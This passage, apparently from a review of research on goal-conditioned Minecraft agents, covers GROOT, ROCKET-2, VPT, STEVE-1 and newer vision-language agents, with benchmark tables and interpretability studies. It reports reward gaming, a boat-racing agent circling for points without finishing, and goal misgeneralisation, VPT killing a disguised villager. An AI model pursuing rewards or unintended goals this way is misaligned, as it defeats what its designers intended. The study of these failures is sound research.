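GROOT's goals come from video, so a user can make a new goal by editing clips. Cai and colleagues joined a clip of tree chopping to a clip of animal hunting and found that the resulting embedding lay between those of the two originals. Given the joined video, GROOT chopped trees when it started in a forest and hunted when it started among animals. Over ten episodes, it did each task about 60% as well as it did with the matching single video. The policy may have learned something like "one of these two activities is under way" and used the scene to determine which. This is useful for a planner that needs to give the policy several options at once, but it doesn't show that GROOT can hold two aims and plan to meet both.

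The team's longest test was finding diamonds, which mostly lie between the 7th and 14th layers above the bottom of the world. The agent began with a diamond pickaxe and night vision. It first followed a video of digging straight down, and the software switched to a video of mining horizontally once the agent passed below layer 12. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 ten-minute runs, and STEVE-1 in none. STEVE-1 usually dug down to the unbreakable rock at the bottom and got stuck there, since tunnelling horizontally and tunnelling down look almost the same in a clip of less than a second.

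Four successes against none is weak evidence. If the two agents were equally good, all four would go to GROOT by chance about one time in 18. The depth records are stronger evidence, because GROOT stayed at the same depth for long stretches. Still, a person knew where diamonds lie, chose the two activities and decided when to switch. *VistaWise* (2025), which compares agents on the whole task of obtaining a diamond, lists GROOT at 5% and STEVE-1 at 4% on the first milestones, and both at zero on the diamond.

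Cai and colleagues concede that GROOT is "quite sensitive to the selection of reference videos". They attribute this to training without human guidance, which leaves the network to organise its own goals. The resulting space of goals may not match what a person means by a video. Two recordings that a person would describe as "chopping a tree" can produce different behaviour, and clips of tree chopping and crop harvesting can end up close together in that space because both consist of repeated attacks.

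### GROOT-2: a few labels to pin down the meaning

*GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) attributes this sensitivity to the objective. The loss is the sum of two parts, and very different hidden variables can give nearly the same total. This table shows how, using invented numbers.

| What the hidden variable contains | Cloning loss | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
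| Almost every movement in the clip | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| The task, such as mining the diamond | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Cai and colleagues call the top row "mechanical imitation", in which the policy copies the movements in the reference video and takes little account of its surroundings. The bottom row is "posterior collapse", in which the goal embedding has no influence and the policy acts on the scene alone, much as VPT does. A user wants the middle row, but the objective doesn't favour it. In one of their examples, the reference video shows a player walking forward and mining a diamond. A policy that copies the path walks into lava, because the lava is in a different place in the new world.

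GROOT-2 uses labels to break the tie. The team trained it on 160 million frames of contractor play, about 35% of which carried short text labels derived from the game's event records. Training on the unlabelled part works much as in GROOT, except that the goal prior receives only the first frame. Training changes in two ways on the labelled part.

- The network encodes the text label as a goal embedding, and the policy must predict the recorded actions from that embedding.
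- The video encoder must give high probability to the same embedding when it watches the clip. The software holds the text embedding fixed in this step, so the video encoder moves towards the label and not the other way round.

One label covers many clips with different paths and different trees, so its embedding can't contain the movements of any one of them. Pulling the video embeddings towards it should therefore make them drop the path and keep the target. This also lets GROOT-2 accept text instructions.

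Cai and colleagues extended their benchmark to 100 tasks and ran each 30 times. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of agents that received a video or image prompt and of VPT, which received no prompt.

| Task group | VPT | STEVE-1 | GROOT | GROOT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 11 | 15 | 18 | 37 |
| Hunt | 20 | 10 | 28 | 48 |
| Ride | 7 | 38 | 26 | 51 |
| Breed | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
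| Craft | 4 | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Mine | 7 | 10 | 22 | 36 |
| Interact | 21 | 40 | 57 | 63 |
| Plant | 22 | 43 | 75 | 77 |

The labels helped most where the target moves. When hunting, GROOT kept repeating the attack action, whereas GROOT-2 followed the animal. The labels made almost no difference to planting, where the same movements work nearly anywhere.

A simulated robot arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table gives a cleaner test of whether GROOT-2 separates movement from intent. The blocks lie in different places each time, so copying the arm's path from the reference video nearly always fails. The full version succeeded in 76% of attempts, while a version trained without the labelled part of the loss succeeded in about 10%. Recordings of the version without it showed the arm tracing the reference path and ignoring the blocks' colours and shapes. In a related experiment, raising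 the share of labelled recordings from none to a quarter lifted success on text instructions from 10% to 65%, but raising it from 50% to 80% added only one percentage point.

GROOT-2 thus separates copying a path from acting on a target, at least for targets like those in the labels. It also improved on some tasks without labels. For example, mountain climbing never appeared with a text instruction, but GROOT-2 did five times better at it when the team added all the unlabelled data. However, "human intention" in this work means the label attached to a clip, which in Minecraft came from an event log of which block broke or which item the player picked up. The training aligns the goal embedding with what people consider the goal of a clip. It does not show whether the policy would try another method of reaching that goal when the usual one fails.

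### ROCKET-2: marking the target from another viewpoint

It is hard to specify which of two identical things you mean using text or video. A user who wants the sheep in the right-hand pen has to describe its position in words or film someone else hunting there. *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user mark the target on an image instead. The user takes any view of the area in which the target is visible, outlines the target, and names a type of interaction, such as "break", "use" or "approach". The agent may be standing somewhere else and may not see the target.

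An earlier agent, ROCKET-1, needed the target outlined on its own current view, so nobody could mark a target hidden behind a wall. Other models had to find the target and redraw its outline as the agent turned, which made ROCKET-1 slow.

The training data again come from contractor play. The software finds a moment when the player interacts with something, such as a chest or a sheep, and identifies the object. SAM-2, a model that outlines objects in video, then tracks it through the preceding frames. Every outlined frame shows the same object from a different angle, so any one of them can serve as the user's picture. As with STEVE-1, the label comes from what the player did next, but it refers to a particular object in a particular place rather than the look of a scene.

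The policy learned to use these pictures only moderately well from behavioural cloning alone. Cai and colleagues therefore had the network also predict, at every frame, whether the target is in view and, if so, where its centre is on the screen. They compared three versions on walking to a particular house in a village, mining an emerald and opening the left of two chests.

| Training | Average success |
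|---|---|
| Cloning only | 65% |
| Cloning and target visibility | 71% |
| Cloning, target visibility and target position | 94% |

On a benchmark of 12 tasks, ROCKET-2 matched or exceeded ROCKET-1's best results in most cases while running three to six times faster. STEVE-1 and GROOT stayed below 20% on most of the tasks, partly because the scoring is strict enough to fail an agent for killing a sheep in the wrong pen.

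In one of the team's case studies, a user marks a hay bale behind a house. The agent starts on the opposite side, where it can see only the house. As it explores around the house, its estimate of the chance that the target is in view rises, and it walks up to the bale. It went round different sides in different runs. This comes closer to the test that STEVE-1's trials left out, because the agent reaches the same outcome by different routes, which a policy that only copied a path would not do. However, players in the recordings also walk round houses, and Cai and colleagues present the case as an example, without a success rate.

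When the agent pursues a distant target for a long time, its predicted position for the target drifts off the object, since training used a memory of only 128 frames. When the user's view and the agent's differ greatly, the agent sometimes stops one step short, and giving it a new picture helps. Cai and colleagues also tried pictures from a different world, so the marked object didn't exist in the agent's own. Given an aerial picture of a house, the agent searched its world and walked to a similar house. Given a picture of a player building a bridge on a savanna, it stacked blocks into a pillar in a forest and then began to build sideways, but didn't complete a bridge.

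ROCKET-2's network has to represent where its target is, because it is trained to predict that location. Cloning does not require this of STEVE-1 or GROOT. Later policies of this type add training with rewards.

### The strongest controllers of late 2025 and 2026

Since ROCKET-2, much of the work has moved to larger models. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes the shift from policies that learn from gameplay video to *vision-language models*, language models that also take images as input. Researchers either train such a model further to output mouse and keyboard actions, or use one as a planner that instructs a smaller policy.

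*OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a strong model trained by imitation alone and a benchmark of more than 800 hand-checked tasks. The model has seven billion parameters and writes a short plan before each action. Told to chop down a tree, it first outputs something like "approach the oak log at this point on the screen", then the key presses that bring it closer. A program generated the training examples by applying rules to the contractors' recordings. Because the extra writing takes time, versions of the model that write plans choose about one action a second, whereas the game accepts 20.

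The next table gives average success rates on the full benchmark. "Embodied" tasks involve finding and breaking blocks, and menu tasks involve crafting and smelting. JARVIS-VLA is an earlier vision-language agent.

| Agent | Embodied | Menus | Combat | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% | no |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% | no |
| ROCKET-1 | 18.9% | 0.0% | 27.9% | no |
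| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% | no |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | no |
| GROW | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% | yes |

STEVE-1's 8% seems inconsistent with the 12 of 13 tasks that Lifshitz and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of tasks. They say earlier agents were trained and tested on a narrow set of common activities and scored close to zero on less common ones, such as fishing or fighting a creeper. Scores also vary between tests. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) reports single-task scores of 19.7% for STEVE-1, 45.5% for JARVIS-VLA and 61.1% for its own agent, but cautions that the agents differ in size and training data.

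*GROW* has the highest published scores on the full benchmark, where the previous best figures were 50.4%, 39.1% and 39.2%. Its agent first learns by imitating three million recorded steps, then trains with rewards on eight tasks. Agents trained by imitation alone reach at best about 30% to 37% in a category. Another of Wang and colleagues' models, which passes a screen position to a separate small policy, scored 37.1% on embodied tasks but only 6.7% on menus.

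The other leading agent is HiSTEVE. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 85.0% on a different benchmark of 20 tasks with three attempts each, where the strongest OpenHA model scored 65.0%. On the OpenHA tasks, the paper reports 37.4%. That figure seems to cover a 30-task subset, because the paper's figures for older agents match those Wang and colleagues gave for that subset. The paper doesn't compare HiSTEVE with GROW, so there is no direct ranking of the two.

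HiSTEVE's ablations separate the effect of imitation from the rest. Tang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy in stages, then used GPT-4o to direct it. GPT-4o chooses the next short task from a fixed list, records progress and decides whether to continue, retry or change the plan.

| Version | 20 short tasks | OpenHA tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.4% | 29.5% | 7.1% |
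| With added training on Minecraft facts | 65.1% | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| With reward training as well | 80.7% | 37.7% | 14.3% |
| With planner and memory as well | 85.0% | 37.4% | 25.0% |

The 14 long tasks give the agent only a final objective. Reward training made the policy much more reliable on short tasks but did not help on the long ones, where the planner improved results. *MineEvolve* (2026) reports a similar pattern over 70 long tasks. STEVE-1 alone succeeded 7.3% of the time, while JARVIS-1, which puts a language-model planner above a low-level policy, succeeded between 41% and 44% of the time.

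HiSTEVE also needs a separate network to detect when a task is finished. The network takes recent frames and the policy's internal state as input, and it was correct in 86.3% of test cases, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. A separate check like this fills the gap that STEVE-1's training left about what to do after success. In HiSTEVE, the planner and its notes hold the long-term objective, success is judged mostly by the detector and the planner, and the policy receives one short instruction at a time.

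## What the policies do without a usable instruction

Scores for systems that combine a policy with a planner can't show what the policy would do alone. Researchers have learned more about that by withholding the instruction, asking for something that takes several steps to reach, and examining the network while it plays.

### An hour of play with no instruction

Baker and colleagues let VPT play 2,500 hour-long survival games straight after its training on web video. It chopped trees and turned some of the logs into planks. It hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, made dye from flowers, killed zombies at night and took rare items from village chests. It also climbed by building pillars, repeatedly jumping and placing a block under its feet before it landed.

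Each of these activities is coherent for a few seconds or longer, but the play makes almost no progress over an hour. VPT made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, or about one every five hours, whereas the contractors made 5.44 an hour. VPT never progressed to wooden tools, the next step after a table.

Clumsiness with the crafting menu could explain part of the gap. Baker and colleagues tested how much more practice would help by continuing the cloning on a subset of the same web videos, chosen for descriptions such as "let's play episode 1". The policy then made 2.5 times as many tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs, but it did nothing new. It had already trained on these videos, so the extra training probably changed only how often it did things it could already do. Cloning on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house had a much larger effect. The policy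 made 213 times as many tables, and it made wooden and stone tools for the first time. If the starting rate was the same 0.19 tables an hour, that is about 40 an hour, seven times the contractors' rate. A player needs a new table only after moving somewhere else, so crafting them at that rate looks more like a habit copied from the recordings than a step towards a goal.

Play like VPT's arguably shows goals on a scale of seconds. To get a log, the policy has to hold the attack button for three seconds without looking away, and a pillar is useful only once it is tall. The recorded players, however, had much longer-term goals. Someone who chops four logs is usually about to make a table, but that plan isn't on the screen, and VPT's memory covers only the last 6.4 seconds. It can only continue as some player in its data might have done, and different players had different plans. Such a policy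 would start many things that people start but seldom finish those that take minutes.

If a policy has an overall aim, its earlier actions should set up later ones, as when a player turns logs into planks, makes a crafting table from the planks, and uses the table to make a pickaxe. VPT turned some logs into planks, made a table about once in five hours, and made no pickaxe. This is reasonable evidence against an aim on the scale of minutes, but weak evidence about shorter ones.

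Surroundings can also supply a purpose that the policy lacks, as the snowy plain did for Cai and colleagues' agent. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial video games and learned by behavioural cloning from recordings with written instructions. In No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, SIMA completed 34% of its tasks, and a version without language input still completed 11%. In a room with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, the agent may cut the carrot without using the instruction. Some of SIMA's tests therefore fail the agent as soon as it touches the wrong object, and others interrupt one instruction with another to check that it switches. When VPT opens a village chest without being asked, the chest may explain the behaviour as much as anything inside the policy does.

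### Instructions that need several steps

STEVE-1 accepts requests, but a request can ask for something the policy can't reach directly. Lifshitz and colleagues tried two such tasks, building a tower and making wooden planks, and specified the goals with video clips. STEVE-1 almost never succeeded when given only a clip of the final result. They then tried *prompt chaining*, in which a person splits the task into parts and prompts the agent with each in turn for a fixed number of steps. STEVE-1 succeeded half the time when prompted to get dirt and then build a tower, and 70% of the time when prompted to gather logs and then make planks. In the tower runs, it collected dirt until the prompt changed, then gained height quickly as its stock of dirt fell.

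Planning of this kind, often called *means-end reasoning*, means working back from a wanted outcome to something that has to come first, and doing that to bring the outcome about. A person who is asked for a tower and has no blocks will dig to get some first. STEVE-1 didn't do this reliably. In the chained runs, a person had already done the reasoning and gave STEVE-1 the resulting instructions.

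Prompt chaining raised STEVE-1's success at building towers from near zero to 50% with the same weights, so the agent could already dig and build but lacked the step from "tower" to "dirt first". The failure without chaining could still reflect a narrower gap in skill. In a chained run, the agent is already holding dirt when it receives the tower clip, as recorded players are when they build towers. An empty-handed player can seldom gather blocks and raise a tower within the ten seconds that STEVE-1's training labels cover, so few frames of an empty-handed player have a tower label.

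By Bayes' rule, a perfect imitator weights the default probability of each action by how likely the goal is to follow it. If the tower clip almost never followed anything an empty-handed player did, the recordings can't show that digging was a better start than walking off. The weights may then be much the same for every action, which leaves the default behaviour. Lifshitz and colleagues accept that tasks longer than about ten seconds fall outside the range of the training data.

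This explains why STEVE-1 lacks means-end reasoning at this scale, but it leaves open whether a policy of the same design would learn from better data to work backwards from a goal. One result hints that it might. After about 60 million frames of training, STEVE-1 sometimes gathered logs and then built a small tower when given only the tower clip. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect a simpler cause. The tower in their clip was made of logs, so the agent may have responded to the wood in the picture without connecting it to a need for material. Showing a clip of a stone tower to an agent standing among trees would help separate the two explanations, since an agent looking for material could still gather the nearby wood.

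Such questions are hard to settle in Minecraft, because a failure there can come from vision, mouse control, navigation or planning. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) built small counterparts of VPT, MineCLIP and STEVE-1 for Crafter, a flat grid game with Minecraft-like crafting and 22 achievements. They used recordings of 20,000 games played by expert agents that they had trained with rewards. Agents in which a planner passed subgoals to the instruction-following policy did better on long tasks than agents without a planner. Crafter requires less low-level skill than Minecraft, since it has no three-dimensional view and no mouse to aim, so the result favours the view that sequencing is the weak point.

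However, it doesn't rule out the explanation from training data. A Crafter player may place a table, make a pickaxe and make a sword in three consecutive steps, so Park and colleagues cut the recordings at the boundaries between events and drew each goal from within a single piece. Their policy, like STEVE-1, was trained on no examples in which one achievement was a means to the next.

SIMA's training had the same limit, since it concentrated on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the original agent could only turn an instruction and the current images into key presses and mouse movements. Its successor is built on Google's Gemini models and can reason in text before it acts and adapt its behaviour accordingly. The missing steps then come from a model trained on a great deal of human planning.

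### Keeping its place with six seconds of memory

The version of VPT trained with rewards for the diamond-pickaxe chain completes long sequences by itself. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines how this network works. The network has about 250 million parameters, half as many as the largest VPT. It consistently goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and continues down the chain, and it gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes. When it makes a diamond pickaxe, it takes between 3 and 10 minutes, though its memory covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

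Much of the information the agent needs may be on the screen. A player whose row of tools includes a stone pickaxe but no iron one probably needs iron ore. But the agent also copes when items are in unusual slots, or in parts of the inventory that are visible only when the menu is open. Jucys and colleagues took this as a sign that memory helps, and examined the network's *attention weights*, which set how much each remembered frame contributes to the current computation. Across the network's 64 attention heads, the units that compute these weights, the last three or four frames always received attention, as did a few older ones. The older frames often showed a turning point, such as a dirt block or a piece of cobblestone breaking, or the message for making a first stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest that these key frames let the network recognise the current stage of the task, but they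 call the idea speculative.

Their interventions support the idea that memory matters. When they reset the memory at every step, the agent barely reached a tree, chopped one log and never crafted anything. When they replaced 128 consecutive frames with solid red, erasing the agent's view of the recent past, its probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames because a tree stood in front of it, but its probabilities for turning the camera took much longer to recover. In another test, they showed the inventory screen for a single frame, and one attention head concentrated on that frame for most of the time it stayed in memory.

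The agent in these findings can follow a long task without keeping a long plan. The game stores its progress in the tools, the items and the hole already dug, and a few seconds of memory help the network to read that progress. The network may not represent any intention to make a diamond pickaxe, and its behaviour would still tend towards making one. A trained-in goal requires only that tendency, though an observer who watched only the ten minutes of purposeful play might credit the agent with a steady intention.

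### Two runs, and then five hundred

Jucys and colleagues also put the agent in unusual situations, but caution that several of the results are anecdotal. In one test, they gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. In training, mining the diamond had earned 20 times the reward of chopping a log, but the agent normally starts an episode by chopping. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second.

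Two runs provide almost no evidence about the agent's preference. If the agent chose the ore with probability p, the chance of one result of each kind would be 2p(1 − p), which is above 10% for every p between 6% and 94%. A larger sample would help less than one might hope, because an agent with ten minutes can take both, and the order hardly affects the total reward. To test for a preference, the experimenter would have to let the agent take only one.

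A second test shows how misleading one episode can be. Jucys and colleagues started the agent with enough logs for a crafting table, to find out what triggers the decision to make one. It ran about, opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. They hadn't recorded the episode, and it took more than 500 further episodes for the behavior to happen again. Each episode takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time, so getting the recording took about 125 hours.

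The ordinary result is more informative than the strange one. In most of the other episodes, the agent crafted with the logs it had been given and went on with the task. It normally starts by chopping, so it had skipped a step it didn't need. This resembles the test missing from STEVE-1's trials, in which the starting point changes and the outcome stays the same. A policy that followed a fixed routine would have gone to the trees anyway. But recorded players who have logs also go on to make planks, so the agent may have recognised a familiar stage and continued from there without considering what the logs were for.

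### The villager under the leaves

The best-known result from this work concerns the game's villagers, harmless characters who walk about and trade. Vision networks often recognise objects by accidental features, and Jucys and colleagues guessed that VPT might mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk if there were leaves overhead. The agent sometimes attacked villagers who happened to stand under trees, but stopped when they ran away. The researchers then replaced an oak's trunk with a villager, held in place by four invisible blocks. The agent usually went for this "villager-tree", and in about 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

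They describe this as *goal misgeneralisation*, a failure in which an agent in a novel situation competently pursues an unintended goal. A standard example is an agent that learns to collect a coin in game levels where the coin always lies at the far right. When someone moves the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand end. It still runs and jumps as well as before, but it pursues the wrong goal.

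The villager case fits this definition badly. The simplest explanation is that the agent still tends towards getting wood and has mistaken a villager for wood. Several of Jucys and colleagues' observations support this. Their visualisation of one of the network's image layers showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. In one run, the agent attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, though the inventory was empty. The policy also seems to have been less confident about the villager than about real wood. It often attacks a real tree with a probability above 99.99%. When the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99%, it left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, though it then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

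Perhaps, though, training never produced a tendency towards wood, only a tendency to hit brown, upright things under leaves. The two tendencies lead to the same behaviour in normal worlds but not at the villager-tree, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralisation. The observations so far fit this reading too, including the inventory check, which could be part of a routine. One way to tell would be to watch what the agent does after the villager dies without yielding any logs. An agent after wood should come to prefer real trunks, at least while the failure is within its memory, whereas an agent that tends to hit trunk-like things should go straight to the next villager. Jucys and colleagues ran about 100 episodes with two villagers under leaves, one on each side. The agent went for each about half the time, ran past both towards distant trees in several cases and turned round once.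 They report only these paths, so this test has yet to be done.

Another of their experiments suggests that the two readings may not be fully distinct for this network. They recorded the activations of an early layer when the agent faced a tree, subtracted those for an empty field, and added three times the difference while the agent played. The agent kept punching the air where there were no trees. When they reversed the difference, it didn't punch a tree directly in front of it. Distinguishing a false belief from a wrong goal assumes that an agent has a picture of the world and, separately, an outcome it tends towards. If a signal for "tree" leads almost directly to attacking, there is little else to count as the goal.

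On the present evidence, perceptual error is a better description than a misplaced goal, because it assumes only one mistake and explains the lower confidence. More varied images of villagers should correct a perceptual error, while a misplaced goal would require changing what the training rewards or demonstrates.

STEVE-1 provides cases that suit the label better. Lifshitz and colleagues relate goal misgeneralisation to its habit of punching the nearest animal when the clip shows a cow. A sheep doesn't look much like a cow, and the agent's behaviour is competent, so the goal embedding may well have conveyed something like "punch an animal". Jucys and colleagues placed STEVE-1 in a village and told it to chop trees, and it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. Village houses often contain logs, so an agent that tended towards wood would do well there, and the behaviour is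 a failure only because the instruction mentioned trees. In both cases the behaviour serves an outcome other than the given goal, whereas the villager supplied nothing that a wood-gathering agent could use.

### Searching for goals inside a network

If an agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it has a goal, one can look for a goal in the network's activations. A preliminary experiment tried this on a reward-trained agent with about 5 million parameters in Craftax, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. The experimenter trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations to predict which goal or subgoal the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's raw input, because a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. The accuracy was therefore no evidence that the network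 represented a goal of its own. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found didn't make the agent pursue a different goal.

Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter made copies of the agent, trained each further on a single objective such as killing cows, and moved a small part of the changed weights into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the copy on its objective. Each objective had its own set of weights, and the experimenter found no common mechanism that could be redirected to any chosen goal. The experimenter concluded that the agent had goal-specific reflexes that were at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable capacity for long-horizon reasoning.

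Most objectives in the transplant experiment were things the original agent already did because the game rewards them, so the extra training may only have strengthened an existing reflex, such as gathering coal. A successful transplant also does not show that the original network stored its goal in the transplanted weights. Their new values came from further reward training, so the experiment shows only that a small change to them is enough to redirect the agent.

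The failure of the probes is even weaker evidence, as work on Sokoban shows. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make it unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent trained on Sokoban with rewards and without any built-in model of the game's rules. Probes for concepts relevant to planning found plans forming in the activations, and interventions on those plans changed what the agent did. The agent began forming plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computing time before acting. Its planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), on how a Sokoban network plans, notes that probes of networks for mazes, Othello and chess had mostly identified what the networks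 represent but not the algorithm they run.

So a network can learn to plan from rewards alone, and probes can find the plan when they test for the right concept. Probes may have found nothing similar in Craftax because the agent has no plan. Sokoban requires thinking ahead, whereas a Craftax player can get far by choosing each action based on the current inventory, and the chain to a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft is similar. But the network may also store a goal in a form that a linear probe can't read, or have a goal that the experimenter didn't test for.

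Jucys and colleagues' search of VPT has similar gaps. They switched off each of the 8,192 attention outputs, one at a time, on every frame of a 15-second recording with a villager-tree, and measured the change in the probability of attack. The changes were noticeable only where the policy was already uncertain. A goal spread over many outputs would survive the loss of any one, and the researchers didn't test whole circuits. They also studied only one trained network, and compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". A network trained from a different random seed might not attack the villager.

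Interpretability research on agents of this kind has only begun. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), which studies robot policies that take written instructions, finds relatively little earlier work on robotics. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) states that studies of sequential decision-making have been limited to toy environments or static settings. One promising tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to instruction-following robot policies and tests whether a policy uses a feature by holding that feature at a high value while the policy runs.

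STEVE-1 would be easier to study than VPT in one respect, because its goal enters the network at a known place, as a vector added to each frame. It is still unknown whether later layers compare the scene with that goal and measure progress, as Colas and colleagues' definition of a goal requires, or whether the vector only shifts the odds of each action. SIMA's network must make some such comparison, since it was also trained to predict whether the goal had been completed. The accuracy of HiSTEVE's completion detector doesn't show whether its policy does the same, because the detector may rely on recent frames rather than on the policy's internal state.

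## What reward training adds

Comparing a policy before and after reinforcement learning shows what reward training adds to imitation. VPT allows a fairly direct comparison because Baker and colleagues trained several starting networks, including one with random weights, on the same reward.

### A reward for every step to a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues gave the agent ten minutes in a new world and rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. To write the reward, they worked backwards from the pickaxe, adding the three diamonds and two sticks it takes, then the iron pickaxe that mines diamonds, and so on. They valued each kind of item at 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, with more for later items, and divided that value by the number a player needs. Without the division, an agent might pile up planks instead of making a crafting table.

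| Item | Points for each | Number that earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 |
| Planks | 1/20 | 20 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 | 1 of each |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 |
| Iron ore, iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 of each |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit |

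An agent can earn at most 24 points before its first diamond. After that, only time limits its score, because the team wanted it to keep mining diamonds and making pickaxes. By contrast, the iron-pickaxe reward in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* has a cap on every item.

Rewards without a cap can lead an agent to collect points instead of completing its task. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the race. An agent can't do the same with diamond ore in Minecraft, because the ore doesn't reappear after it is mined.

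Training took about 1.4 million episodes, or about 230,000 hours of play, more than three times the length of the web video VPT had learned from. The results depended heavily on the starting point.

| Starting point | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Got a few sticks by breaking leaves, never collected logs reliably |
| VPT after web video | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but not smelting iron |
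| VPT after extra cloning on early-game videos | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players with the same objective got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, diamonds in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent got an iron pickaxe more often than people did, but a diamond pickaxe much less often. Each row comes from a single training run, but the gaps between rows are large.

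Reward training took VPT only as far as furnaces without the extra cloning on early-game videos, but all the way to diamonds with it, even though the cloning by itself had only made VPT do familiar things more often. Reward can strengthen only what an agent already does at least occasionally. A policy that never smelts iron is never rewarded for smelting it, and Baker and colleagues suspect that this is why the run without the extra cloning stopped at furnaces.

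### The penalty for leaving the default behaviour

Reward training can also destroy skills before they become useful. VPT had trained on videos of people smelting iron, so it may have had some tendency to smelt when standing at a furnace with ore. Early in reward training, the agent never gets that far, so updates that improve its wood-chopping might erase that tendency long before smelting could earn any reward.

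To prevent this, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty to the training objective:

ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ),

where π_pt is the pretrained policy, which stays fixed, π_θ is the policy in training and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Where no action seems better than another, the penalty makes the agent play as its default behaviour would. Reinforcement learning more often uses a bonus for randomness at this point, but random key presses almost never lead anywhere in Minecraft.

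The order of the two policies that Baker and colleagues chose, KL(π_pt, π_θ), penalises the loss of rare behaviours more heavily than the reverse order would. Suppose the pretrained policy gives a 5% probability to the click that starts smelting, and training on earlier steps lets this fall to 0.01%. Counting all other actions as one, KL(π_pt, π_θ) is 0.05 log(0.05/0.0001) + 0.95 log(0.95/0.9999), or about 0.26. In the reverse order it would be only about 0.05.

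They started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of updates. After 4,000 rounds, roughly the length of the run, it was

0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027,

or about 14% of its initial value. In principle, a shrinking penalty lets the policy eventually move as far from its default behaviour as the reward requires. In practice the run ended with some of the penalty still in force, so the finished agent is a compromise between earning points and playing like the people in the videos.

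Without the penalty, the agent that started from early-game cloning stalled after 100,000 episodes. It got only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already obtain. Forgetting is the likely explanation, but the runs with and without the penalty also used different learning rates. The run without it learned nothing useful at the standard rate, so the team used a rate about a seventh as high, the best of five they tried.

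### A trained-in goal or a sharper habit

Reward training gives the agent a goal in the minimal sense that its play tends towards a diamond pickaxe, but a chain of well-practised habits, each leading to the next, could produce the same play.

The training favours habits because its algorithm discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per action. A reward 1,000 actions away, or 50 seconds, counts for 37% of its value, and one 10,000 actions away counts for about 0.005%. According to Baker and colleagues, people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond once they have an iron pickaxe, so the reward for diamonds can have had almost no direct effect on how the agent chops its first log. The training strengthened the pursuit of whatever item came next, and the items lead to a diamond pickaxe because the researchers rewarded each step.

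Other details suggest that the agent did more than copy human players. It makes iron pickaxes more reliably than people do, and it learned to go back to crafting tables it had placed earlier. The quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves the agent without a table for making the stone pickaxe. Human players make stone tools about 1,400 actions after wooden ones, and about a quarter of the reward remains after discounting over that interval, so training could have taught the agent not to abandon its table. However, recorded players also return to their tables, so the reward may only have made an existing habit more frequent.

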